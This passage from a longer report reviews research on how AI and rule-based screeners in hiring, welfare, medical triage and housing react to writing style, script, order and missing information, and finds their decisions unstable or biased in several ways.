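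When a model did choose between equals, it sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" for two résumés with similar formatting. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training models to answer questions decisively makes them less likely to call a tie. The equal pairs differed in both wording and demographic signals, so these results can't show which one influenced a model's choice.

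The models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average with real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum than with the constructed software engineering résumés. The figures in the table are therefore probably optimistic.

### The same qualifications in five forms

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tests presentation more directly. Chen and Xiao took 17 occupations from O*NET, the American government's database of jobs, and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They wrote each of the 102 profiles in five forms. The original used bullet points. The others added redundant summary sentences, turned the bullets into paragraphs, rewrote the text in polished AI prose, or scrambled the layout as a faulty document converter might.

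A program then checked that each résumé kept every required fact and added no new skills, and 505 of the 510 passed. Each model received one résumé at a time and scored it against the job requirements. Chen and Xiao compared the scores afterwards.

The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of the pairs that had one, but changing the form of the résumés changed 29.6% of its decisions. Mistral 7B got 64.4% of the pairs right and changed 41.4% of its decisions. Two older programs that only match words changed just 4% and 5% of theirs, largely because the rewrites kept the key phrases. Their stability was of little use because they recognised the stronger candidate less than half the time.

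These flip rates do not show that the models favour polish, because both candidates in a pair always appeared in the same form and an equal bonus to both cancels out. Suppose one candidate scores 72 and another 68 when both use bullet points. If polishing adds 6 to each, the decision stays the same, even though the model favours polish. If it adds 2 to the first and 8 to the second, the second leads by 76 to 74 and the decision flips. A flip therefore shows that the change in form affected the two candidates unequally. It may even correct a mistake, as Chen and Xiao point out.

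The rates also include some flips between closely matched candidates. Each job has six candidates, which makes fifteen possible pairs, and in three of those pairs both candidates are at the same level. A tiny change in either score can break a tie between them, and that counts as a flip. Chen and Xiao also give no background rate for unchanged text, whereas Priest gave one for bank complaints.

Chen and Xiao report how often each form of presentation changed the decisions of one model, Qwen2.5 7B. The scrambled layout changed 47.2% of decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and redundant sentences 25.2%. Chen and Xiao treat these figures only as an illustration, because the model was not clearly better than word matching at finding the stronger candidate. Even so, an applicant can lose out because of the file format they upload.

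The language models in this study are all small, at 2 to 8 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. The best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was among the weakest in Castleman and colleagues' tests. The flip rates may be much lower in the models that large employers buy.

Larger and newer models have their own instabilities. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four models with publicly available weights: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, using Castleman and colleagues' method of adding and removing qualifications. They varied the order in which the models saw the candidates, but not the polish of the résumés.

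All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When a model had to choose one of four candidates, it was most likely to pick the strongest when that candidate came last. Applicants can't control the order of the résumés, and it isn't a defensible reason to choose one.

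Roy and colleagues also found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications much better than verdicts of "shortlist" or "reject" did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. An auditor who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the screener was stable, even though it was shortlisting a candidate who lacked at least half of the job's required qualifications. However, the same score can mean different things in different models. The cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

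### Polished but irrelevant

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested whether polish could make up for missing qualifications by giving résumés from the wrong field to the free versions of popular chatbots in mid-2025. One résumé, submitted for the post of finance director at a division of PepsiCo, described a successful career in the service industry in coherent, professional prose. A second résumé, also from the service industry, used financial terms in senseless ways, such as mentioning overheard conversations about working capital.

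The polished résumé scored poorly, with an average of 15 out of 100 from Grok 3 and 10 from Mistral's Magistral. The same two models gave the second résumé, which used financial terms, 92 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both résumés low scores. GPT-4o identified the second as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience, whereas the essay graders did not recognize BABEL's essays as nonsense.

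Webster submitted each résumé only three times to each model and didn't include a badly written one, so the experiment can't measure how much polished writing helps. It does show that good writing didn't make up for an irrelevant career. It also separates improving the writing from copying the language of the job advertisement, which applicants often do together.

### Summaries that the judge wrote itself

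Large effects appear when a model compares its own writing with a person's. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 real résumés from before language models became widespread. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then saw both summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger one. Xu and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries to guard against the kind of order effect that Roy and colleagues later measured.

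After statistical adjustment for length, tone, grammar and other features of the writing, the larger models showed a *self-preference* of 67% to 82%. This figure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. GPT-4o's self-preference was 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Mistral 7B's self-preference was 28%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had none.

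The two summaries described the same person but weren't perfectly matched. The shortest human summary was three words long, and a quarter had 32 words or fewer. The model could draw on the whole résumé and had instructions to write between 32 and 84 words, so it may often have mentioned relevant facts that the applicant had left out. Adjusting for length and for similarity to the rest of the résumé addresses part of this problem. A second version of the experiment addresses more of it by having the models only revise the wording of the existing summary, with instructions to preserve the applicant's experience and qualifications. The preference was generally weaker in this version, but for some models it still exceeded 90%.

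Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries. Even when they judged the human-written summary better, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose the one they had written themselves. The sample is small, with three people and 30 pairs per comparison, but the result suggests that the models were not simply recognising better writing.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judging model. The model had to pick four of the ten entries. Entries with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. They took roughly 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split. This advantage was far smaller than in direct comparisons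 of two summaries, where the model's own summary almost always won. The advantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

Two simple remedies reduced the preference. Xu and colleagues first told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. This cut self-preference from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% in DeepSeek-V3. They then combined each model's vote with those of two very small models that showed little self-preference, which lowered self-preference to between 23% and 30% for all three.

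The voting remedy may dilute a panel's competence along with its bias, because a judge that can't tell good applications from bad ones will also have no strong preference for its own. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two small models, ranked the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of pairs in Chen and Xiao's test. An employer would need to check that the panel still recognises the better applicant.

### A model's own style or a shared taste

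When GPT-4o chooses a summary by GPT-4o over one by a person, it could be favoring its own text or text by language models in general. If models favor only their own text, applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses. Otherwise, almost any good model would help them.

Xu and colleagues' other comparisons support the second explanation. When models judged their own summaries against those of another model, with the same statistical adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 showed a self-preference of 12% to 15.5%. Llama 3.3 70B showed little self-preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the human ratings were the standard of quality.

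Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for self-preference in another dataset, from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and a human one. In a table of the results with writers down the side and judges across the top, self-preference should appear as higher numbers on the diagonal, where each model judges its own work.

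For products, AI judges chose their own model's description over the human one 78.8% of the time, and another model's description over the human one 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the difference between own-model and other-model preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this in mind. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.

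Some reports of self-preference may also be measurement errors. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that uncertainty in the judges accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. A judge that is unsure which of two answers is right may pick its own for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Some early tests added to the error by not checking whether the judge's own answer was better. Roytburg and colleagues' correction greatly reduced the evidence for self-preference but did not remove it.

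The shared preference may come from familiarity. Żatuchin describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges give higher scores to text with low *perplexity* (text the model can easily predict), whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, and probably text from similar models too. This resembles processing fluency in human readers, though text that is easy for a model to predict may not be easy for a person to read.

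Newer models tend to favor writing by the same models, and they also somewhat favor their own. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below it.

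Most of this advantage disappeared when the judges also saw the CV. The most favoured writer was then only 0.12 points above average, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.44 above to 0.05 below. Xu and colleagues' judges saw only the summaries in the direct comparisons, which may largely explain those very high figures.

Self-preference mattered relatively more once the CV was included. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own an extra 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no extra points.

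Pagan and colleagues then looked at which features of the letters went with high scores, and similarity to the job advertisement was by far the strongest. Part of that is surely merit, because a suitable candidate's letter will have more in common with the advertisement. All nine judges also rewarded longer words. Oppenheimer's student readers marked down essays with long words, so an applicant who writes to score well with a model may annoy the person who reads the letter next. The measured features predicted the scores about as well as knowing which model wrote each letter. The judges therefore seem to respond to ordinary, measurable traits of the text, with little sign that they respond to a hidden signature of the model that wrote it.

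To test whether this could keep anyone from getting a job, Pagan and colleagues ranked the fifty candidates by CV alone and then added letters. For the worst case, they paired the top 25 with letters by Llama 3.1 8B and the bottom 25 with letters by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this difference pushed 1.8 candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, as it did even when everyone used the same writer.

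Pagan and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B to represent applicants who run a small model on a laptop because they can't pay for a subscription. Such people can also use the free versions of commercial chatbots, as Webster did, so the gap between rich and poor applicants may be smaller than this comparison implies. The gap between those who use AI and those who write their own letters could be larger, but this experiment included no human-written letters. None of the judges in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026. Employers who screen thousands of applications may use cheaper models, so the results for mid-range ones are still relevant.

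### Two commercial platforms

Most employers buy a finished hiring product, whose makers add their own instructions and scoring rules to an AI model. The campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. Two staff members acted as candidates, one for a legal officer job and the other for a technologist job. Privacy International posted each job ten times with identical wording, and each candidate applied to every posting of their job with the same CV.

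The scores varied even when nothing else changed. Talenteria gave the legal officer between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist between 1.9 and 3.3. Privacy International later set the platform to reject anyone below 6, a cutoff at which the legal officer could pass on one attempt and be rejected on another. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist 28% in eight of ten attempts. Talenteria's automated video interviews also varied, scoring the same scripted answers for the legal job anywhere from 4.9 to 6.0.

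The candidates then applied with CVs written by ChatGPT, which scored higher on both platforms. Talenteria gave the technologist's new CV 4.57 in every attempt but one, when it gave 4.4, which was still higher than the human-written CV's best score. Manatal gave the ChatGPT CV 55% in some attempts and 78% in others. Privacy International also reports a 3.67-point gap on Talenteria, but this is between the best ChatGPT CV and the worst human-written one, so it exaggerates the typical difference.

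The platforms favoured the ChatGPT CVs even though they were unfinished. They left out the names of employers and universities that the human versions gave, which made them harder to check because a recruiter had no former employer to call. Under "Education", the technologist's ChatGPT CV still had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]".

In Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the candidates wrote their own CVs as bare, untailored lists of education and work experience. For the other version, they pasted the entire job listing into ChatGPT and asked for a CV that used the information in it. The two versions therefore differed in wording, tailoring and some of the facts. Any of these differences could explain the scores, so the scores don't establish that polish was rewarded. Privacy International suggests keyword matching as a possible cause.

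Talenteria (2026) gives much the same explanation in its reply. It denies that the product deliberately favours AI-written CVs and says that a CV that closely follows the advertisement may look more suitable because it contains more matching terms. This is plausible, given how some chatbots responded to Webster's keyword-stuffed résumé and how strongly Pagan and colleagues' judges rewarded similarity to the advertisement. But it offers employers little reassurance, because anyone can now produce a tailored application in seconds.

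The company adds that the test used models from the GPT-4 generation and broad scoring criteria such as "skills". The current product uses the GPT-5 family and draws more specific requirements from each advertisement, and recruiters can now override its scores. More specific criteria should help if the model looks for evidence of each requirement, but could make things worse if it mainly looks for matching words. Manatal did not respond to Privacy International.

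Talenteria also marks short answers to screening questions, and here an applicant can lose by using unexpected terms. One question asked which coding languages the candidate knew, and Privacy International entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and mentioned AI tools. The platform gave this one star out of four and the verdict "No match", because Java and C# were missing and other languages were present. Talenteria says that these questions are for strict requirements such as a licence or permission to work, though the trial version did not explain this on the page where employers set them up. (Filters that reject people with gaps in their employment apply a similarly rigid rule to missing information.)

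A test with two candidates and a free trial can't establish how often real applicants lose out. A better test would separate the three changes that ChatGPT made at once. It could compare the same CV in its original wording, in polished wording with the same facts, and in polished wording that also uses the advertisement's terms. The employer would have to submit each version several times, since Talenteria's scores for one unchanged CV varied by up to 1.73 points.

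## Need stated in informal or broken language

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system much like the one at the fictional benefits office in the opening example. People on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those with low incomes or no work, write to their case managers through an online journal. They send about 2 million messages a month, and some of the writers may be in danger. Staff used to pick out the urgent messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

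### How the journal tool raises a flag

The official record of the replacement, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025), describes a simple program that searches each message for words and phrases using *regular expressions*, which are search patterns that can match several forms of a word. Each pattern has a weight, which the developers estimated from old messages that staff had marked as urgent or left unmarked. The program combines the weights of the patterns it finds into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard.

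The record doesn't list the patterns or weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose every message starts at −5, the pattern "evict" adds 2.2, and "nowhere to go" adds 2.0. The program turns the total into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total in place of the difference between two scores.

"I am being evicted tonight and have nowhere to go" has a total of −0.8, or a probability of 31%. "Getting evikted 2nite no were to go" matches neither pattern, so its total stays at −5 and its probability is 0.7%. With a threshold of 10%, only the first message turns red.

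A program like this doesn't score grammar, politeness or layout. "Evicted nowhere to go" would score the same as the full sentence, and a well-written letter that only hints at trouble could score lower than either. The tool therefore favours people who use the expected words, in spellings the patterns allow for, whether or not they write well.

Developers can write the patterns to allow for misspellings, so that "evict" also matches "evicton". But when DWP's developers prepared the training messages, they removed very infrequent words and phrases, along with punctuation and emojis. If people misspell a word in twenty different ways, each version may be too rare for the model to give it a weight, even if the misspellings are common together. DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk that could make the predictions inaccurate.

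### How many urgent messages it finds

In 2024, about 15 of every 100 messages the tool flagged were urgent (a precision of 15.3%), and it flagged about four-fifths of all urgent messages (a recall of 79.7%). DWP says it expects low precision because urgent messages are rare. The developers worked with 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of about 5.35 million others, a ratio of one to a hundred.

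Out of 1,000 messages labelled urgent, the tool catches 797 and misses 203. Those 797 make up 15.3% of all its flags, so about 4,400 of its roughly 5,200 flags are false alarms. That may be acceptable, since a case manager can dismiss a false alarm quickly.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. The agents who marked the old messages looked only at those containing particular key words, and DWP acknowledges that the data may therefore count some urgent messages as non-urgent. If there were another 200 urgent messages without a key word, and the tool caught none of them, true recall would be 797 out of 1,200, or 66%, although the official figure would still be 79.7%. The 200 is hypothetical, as nobody has published an estimate.

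The labels could also make the tool's precision look worse than it is. If the tool caught 100 of those 200 messages, the official figures would include them as false alarms. Its actual recall would be 75%, and its actual precision would be 17%. The record doesn't include how DWP decided which messages were urgent when it calculated the 2024 figures, so either kind of error is possible.

DWP monitors the tool's accuracy and precision and can retrain it if either becomes unacceptable. Neither figure is much use for finding missed messages, because precision covers only flagged messages and accuracy depends mostly on the many routine ones. On the development data, a tool that never raised a flag would have been 99% accurate. To find the missed messages, someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged ones. The sample would need to be large, because if urgent messages are as rare as in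 that data, every thousand messages read would turn up about two of the hypothetical 200.

PublicTechnology, a British trade news site, notes that case managers read all 2 million messages whether or not the tool flags them. This is the main safeguard, so a badly spelled message should get a late answer rather than none. A delay can still matter a great deal to someone who is losing their home that night. Case managers can also add flags that the tool missed, and developers can use these when they retrain it. This could correct the key-word problem over time if busy staff add the flags. DWP describes the spelling risk as only "partially mitigated".

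### Letters on paper

A separate DWP system processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day, mostly letters and other post that isn't on the department's own forms. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), the system converts each scan to text, including any handwriting, and removes personal details. A language model then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse and risk of suicide. Trained staff review a daily list of the people it flags. The system isn't used to decide who gets a benefit or how much.

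The model is BART, a fairly small language model from Facebook's AI researchers, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. To classify letters with it, developers turn each category into a statement, such as "this person is in financial hardship", and the model estimates whether the letter supports it. This should suit informal writing better than a list of phrases does, because a letter can support the statement without containing any particular word. But another program has to transcribe handwritten letters first, and if it misreads "cant eat" as "cart eat", BART has to classify the misread text.

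The published evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Developers tested the system on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP says the model "performed without failure" on the test set, but gives no precision or recall for real post. Fifteen successes in a row is weak evidence, because a model that failed on 18% of letters would still pass fifteen independent tests about one time in twenty, even if the synthetic letters were as hard to read as real ones.

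After launch, staff reviewed the model's output every day and adjusted its thresholds. That is a better test, but if they looked only at the letters on the daily list, they would have found the false alarms but none of the people the model missed. According to the record, handwriting conversion has "high precision" and no key risk emerged at any stage. That is surprisingly confident, given that the same department warns about spelling in typed messages. As with the journal, though, letters are still handled in the usual way alongside the scanner, so a person it misses is no worse off than before unless staff come to rely on the list.

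### Weak Dutch as a sign of fraud

DWP uses its tools to find people to help, but Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a model to find welfare recipients to investigate, and weak language skills counted directly against them. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on their risk of breaking the rules. It selected an average of about 1,000 people a year with the highest scores. Some had to supply documents, while others had their homes searched by investigators. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

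Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code, along with the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a file of charts. The model used 315 facts about each person. About 20 of them concerned language, including how well the person spoke Dutch and whether they had passed the language requirement for benefits. Others recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance.

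To measure the effect of language, the journalists ran a matched-pair test on records instead of texts. They made two copies of the data, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, left all other facts unchanged, and ran both through the model. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The language requirement had the largest effect of any single language variable. People who hadn't passed it were more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as they would have been if they had passed it about two years earlier.

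There is much less evidence about the caseworkers' impressions. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have any comment recorded in fields such as "attitude", perhaps because they and the caseworker couldn't talk easily. When Lighthouse Reports built the profile of a young migrant worker, the missing comments raised his score slightly. The model could therefore penalise someone for having no comments recorded, but this doesn't show that unfavourable comments had a large effect.

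The journalists had no records of which people had broken the rules, so they couldn't test whether weak Dutch predicted rule-breaking, though it may have. But Rotterdam's label, like the British fraud label that Coston criticises, covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches, so weak Dutch could predict the label well even if it had no relation to honesty.

The model wasn't very good at predicting the label either. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If "50% more accurate" means 1.5 times as many correct selections, about 32 of every 100 people selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated though they had broken none.

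Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias that it couldn't remove. The city later conceded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. That hardly defends the variables, because the model may have treated those residents unfairly too. Writing a better letter wouldn't have helped any of these people, because the model used the city's record of how well they spoke and nothing they wrote.

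### Typos, spaces and tone in messages to doctors

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording more directly, using 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Without changing the medical facts, a program inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and a language model made the patient sound more dramatic or less certain. Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, then judged from each version whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other medical resource.

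The table shows the average effect of five of the edits, in percentage points above the rate for unedited messages. The second column counts changes in either direction, while the other two count only changes towards less care.

| Edit | Changed advice on managing at home | Less care: told to manage at home | Less care: not told to come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
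| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Typos made the advice less stable but didn't clearly push patients towards looking after themselves. Dramatic language and even extra spaces pushed them that way more strongly. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine kinds of edit. That overstates the result, because the paper's 7 to 9% refers to changed recommendations, some of which moved towards more care.

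When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. A faulty web form that adds stray spaces could therefore affect patients unequally, even if they all wrote the same way.

Gourabathina and colleagues intended the typos and spaces to imitate the writing of people with limited English or little experience of computers, but the imitation is rough. Someone still learning English may leave out articles, choose the wrong tense or borrow a word from another language, and scattering typos through fluent prose reproduces little of this. The effect on real patients with limited English could therefore be larger or smaller than the study found.

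### When doctors kept to their decision

As with Priest's rewritten complaints, some edits may have changed the facts by accident. A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addressed this by having doctors judge the cases too. Ten physicians gave 7,356 assessments of cases in original or edited form. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw the same case twice. The study treated the majority decision on the original as correct. Five models then answered the same three questions.

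The edits changed the patient's gender, removed it, or mildly altered the tone, for example by adding an occasional "really" or "maybe". This time they added no typos or extra spaces. On unedited cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%).

The edits could have changed the facts of a case, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. The table gives the change in accuracy on those cases in percentage points, averaged over all four edits.

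| Who decided | Overall | Manage at home | Come in | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

(The last row probably contains a misprint, since its three parts average −10.9. A figure of −10.7 for managing at home would fit the total.)

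These averages combine edits of gender and tone, but some of the separate results for tone are larger. When patients sounded less certain, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether they should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, even though the doctors' decision stayed the same. Dramatic language lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy in judging whether patients could manage at home by 11.5 points. MedGemma-27B looks steadier, but it was the least accurate model to begin with.

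The analysis kept only the cases where the doctors' majority hadn't changed, so the doctors' row in the table was almost bound to look stable. For the tone edits, this excluded between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. Some of those edits may have altered the facts. In other cases, a different set of three doctors may simply have disagreed with the first, as they might have over identical text. The table is good evidence that models change their advice when doctors don't, but it can't show how much steadier doctors are in general. On the full set of cases, which avoids this problem, the doctors were again steadier than most of the models, though they too were less accurate on the messages with an altered tone. Part of that drop in accuracy reflects harder material, because the tone edits covered only the two sets of patient messages, one of which was the hardest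 in the study.

### More care as well as less

In the 2025 study, the edits mostly led to less care. In the 2026 study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, even on unedited messages, and the edits often made this worse. So people who write less confidently or more emotionally sometimes get tests they don't need, rather than too little care.

In two of the published examples, the edit made the patient sound less sure. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. None of the five models recommended a test or referral in the original version, and the doctors agreed. After the edit, all five recommended one. Another patient had found swallowing painful and difficult for a week. The doctors wanted to see this patient and order tests, whichever version they read. The edit changed the complaint to "some difficulty swallowing" and added a question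 about whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Four of the five models then no longer recommended a visit or tests.

A needless test is usually less harmful than a missed illness, but it takes up an appointment that someone else could have used. If a triage system sends too many people to the clinic, the clinic's staff have to sort them again.

The two studies used different models, different edits and different measures of error, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. Only the 2025 study tested typos, and its models are well out of date. The 2026 study used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well be steadier, but neither study can show this.

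### Indian languages in Roman letters

Inserted typos are artificial, but millions of people write in a form that models handle less well. Many speakers of Hindi, Telugu and other Indian languages type them in Roman letters, which is quicker on a phone but has no standard spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to an Indian health charity in five Indian languages, Nepali and English. About four-fifths of the Hindi messages and nearly three-quarters of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters.

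Each model had to label a message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to classify. The table averages results from four of the best models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
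| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised emergencies almost equally well in both scripts. The main difference was in non-emergency messages, where they called clear messages vague about twice as often when the writer had used Roman letters. One person asked in romanised Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry but still labelled it too vague. It did not give that label to "8month pregnancy tips" in English.

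The harm depends on what happens to messages labelled vague. If a nurse replies with a question, a patient with an emergency may be safer with that label than with "non-emergency", which the models gave less often to emergencies described in Roman letters. If vague messages go to the back of the queue, these patients wait longer than others with the same problem.

People who write in Roman letters might also have different problems, or describe them less fully. Khullar and colleagues checked this in several ways. Human annotators agreed with each other about equally often in the two scripts (87.9% and 87.1% of a small sample), so the romanised messages don't seem to have been harder for people to judge. They also had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into both scripts, so the content was the same. The models still did worse on the Roman versions, by an average of 5.4 points on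 a score that combines precision and recall.

Finally, they converted the real romanised messages back into the native script. On the same kind of score, Qwen3-80B rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost level with its 78.2 on messages that people originally wrote in the native script. Most of the gap therefore came from the spelling and script rather than from what the patients said.

Converting every message before triage can cause more emergencies to be missed. When GPT-4o had to rewrite all the messages and reason about them before choosing a label, it caught 51.7% of the romanised emergencies, down from 64.3%. When it first labelled each message as written and then rewrote only those it had called vague, it caught 69.3%. Rewriting apparently removes some evidence of urgency, much as Priest's cleaned-up complaints lost signs of distress.

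Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. They start with the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014, assume that 56% of them write in Roman letters, and apply an average performance loss of 8.6%. This projects what might happen if a model sorted a message from each of those people, and it treats a drop in a combined score as an error rate, so the measured differences in the table are a better guide to the size of the problem.

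### Ranking homeless households

Offices with fewer places than applicants must rank people as well as spot emergencies. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used records from St. Louis, Missouri, where homeless people answer a standard questionnaire about their health, housing history and other risks. Two small language models compared households in pairs and chose which should get the more intensive housing support. The study ranked the households from these choices, then repeated the whole process.

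The rankings changed a great deal between runs. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones have a correlation near 0. For families, the correlation between runs was 0.13 for Llama-3-8B and 0.28 for DeepSeek's 7B model. For young people, DeepSeek's was 0.03. Each run compared a different random 40% of the possible pairs, which probably explains part of the instability. The rankings also bore little relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Critics say those scores are biased and oversimplify people's needs, so a ranking that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong. But whether or not the official scores are sound, a household has grounds for complaint if its place depends on which run the office uses.

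Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on several of the rankings, but their effect was inconsistent. A blank answer about where a family was living was linked to a lower value in one DeepSeek ranking of single adults and to a slightly higher one in a ranking of families.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate two ways in which a ranking can be unreliable. A model may contradict itself within a run, by putting household A above B, B above C and C above A. Or it may produce different rankings in different runs. They measure the contradictions as follows:

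consistency = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

Thirty households allow at most 1,120 circular triples, so a model with 112 scores 0.9. The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis records and on data from a hospital emergency department. In all four datasets, Llama produced the fewest contradictions and Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings. An office that checked only for contradictions or only for repeatability could choose the wrong model.

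Neither study tests whether models favour articulate people. The models were given households' answers to set questions, not letters in the applicants' own words. The measures wouldn't reveal such a bias anyway because, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, the measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. If a model always put the better-written application first, its choices would never contradict each other and its ranking would be the same every time, so it would get full marks on both measures.

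## Complete forms and missing documents

Offices openly require complete forms and files, often for good reason. A well-written account of hardship proves nothing, so officials need documents they can check, such as bank statements.

Suppose a claimant doesn't send a statement of their savings. If the law allows an award only on proof of savings, the statement is a *legal condition*, and officials can't properly pay without it. If the office's website won't accept the claim without the file, the statement is a *gate*, and the case stops before anyone considers it. If a model scores the claim lower because people who sent no statement were usually refused in the past, the missing statement is a *feature*, which the model uses as evidence about the person.

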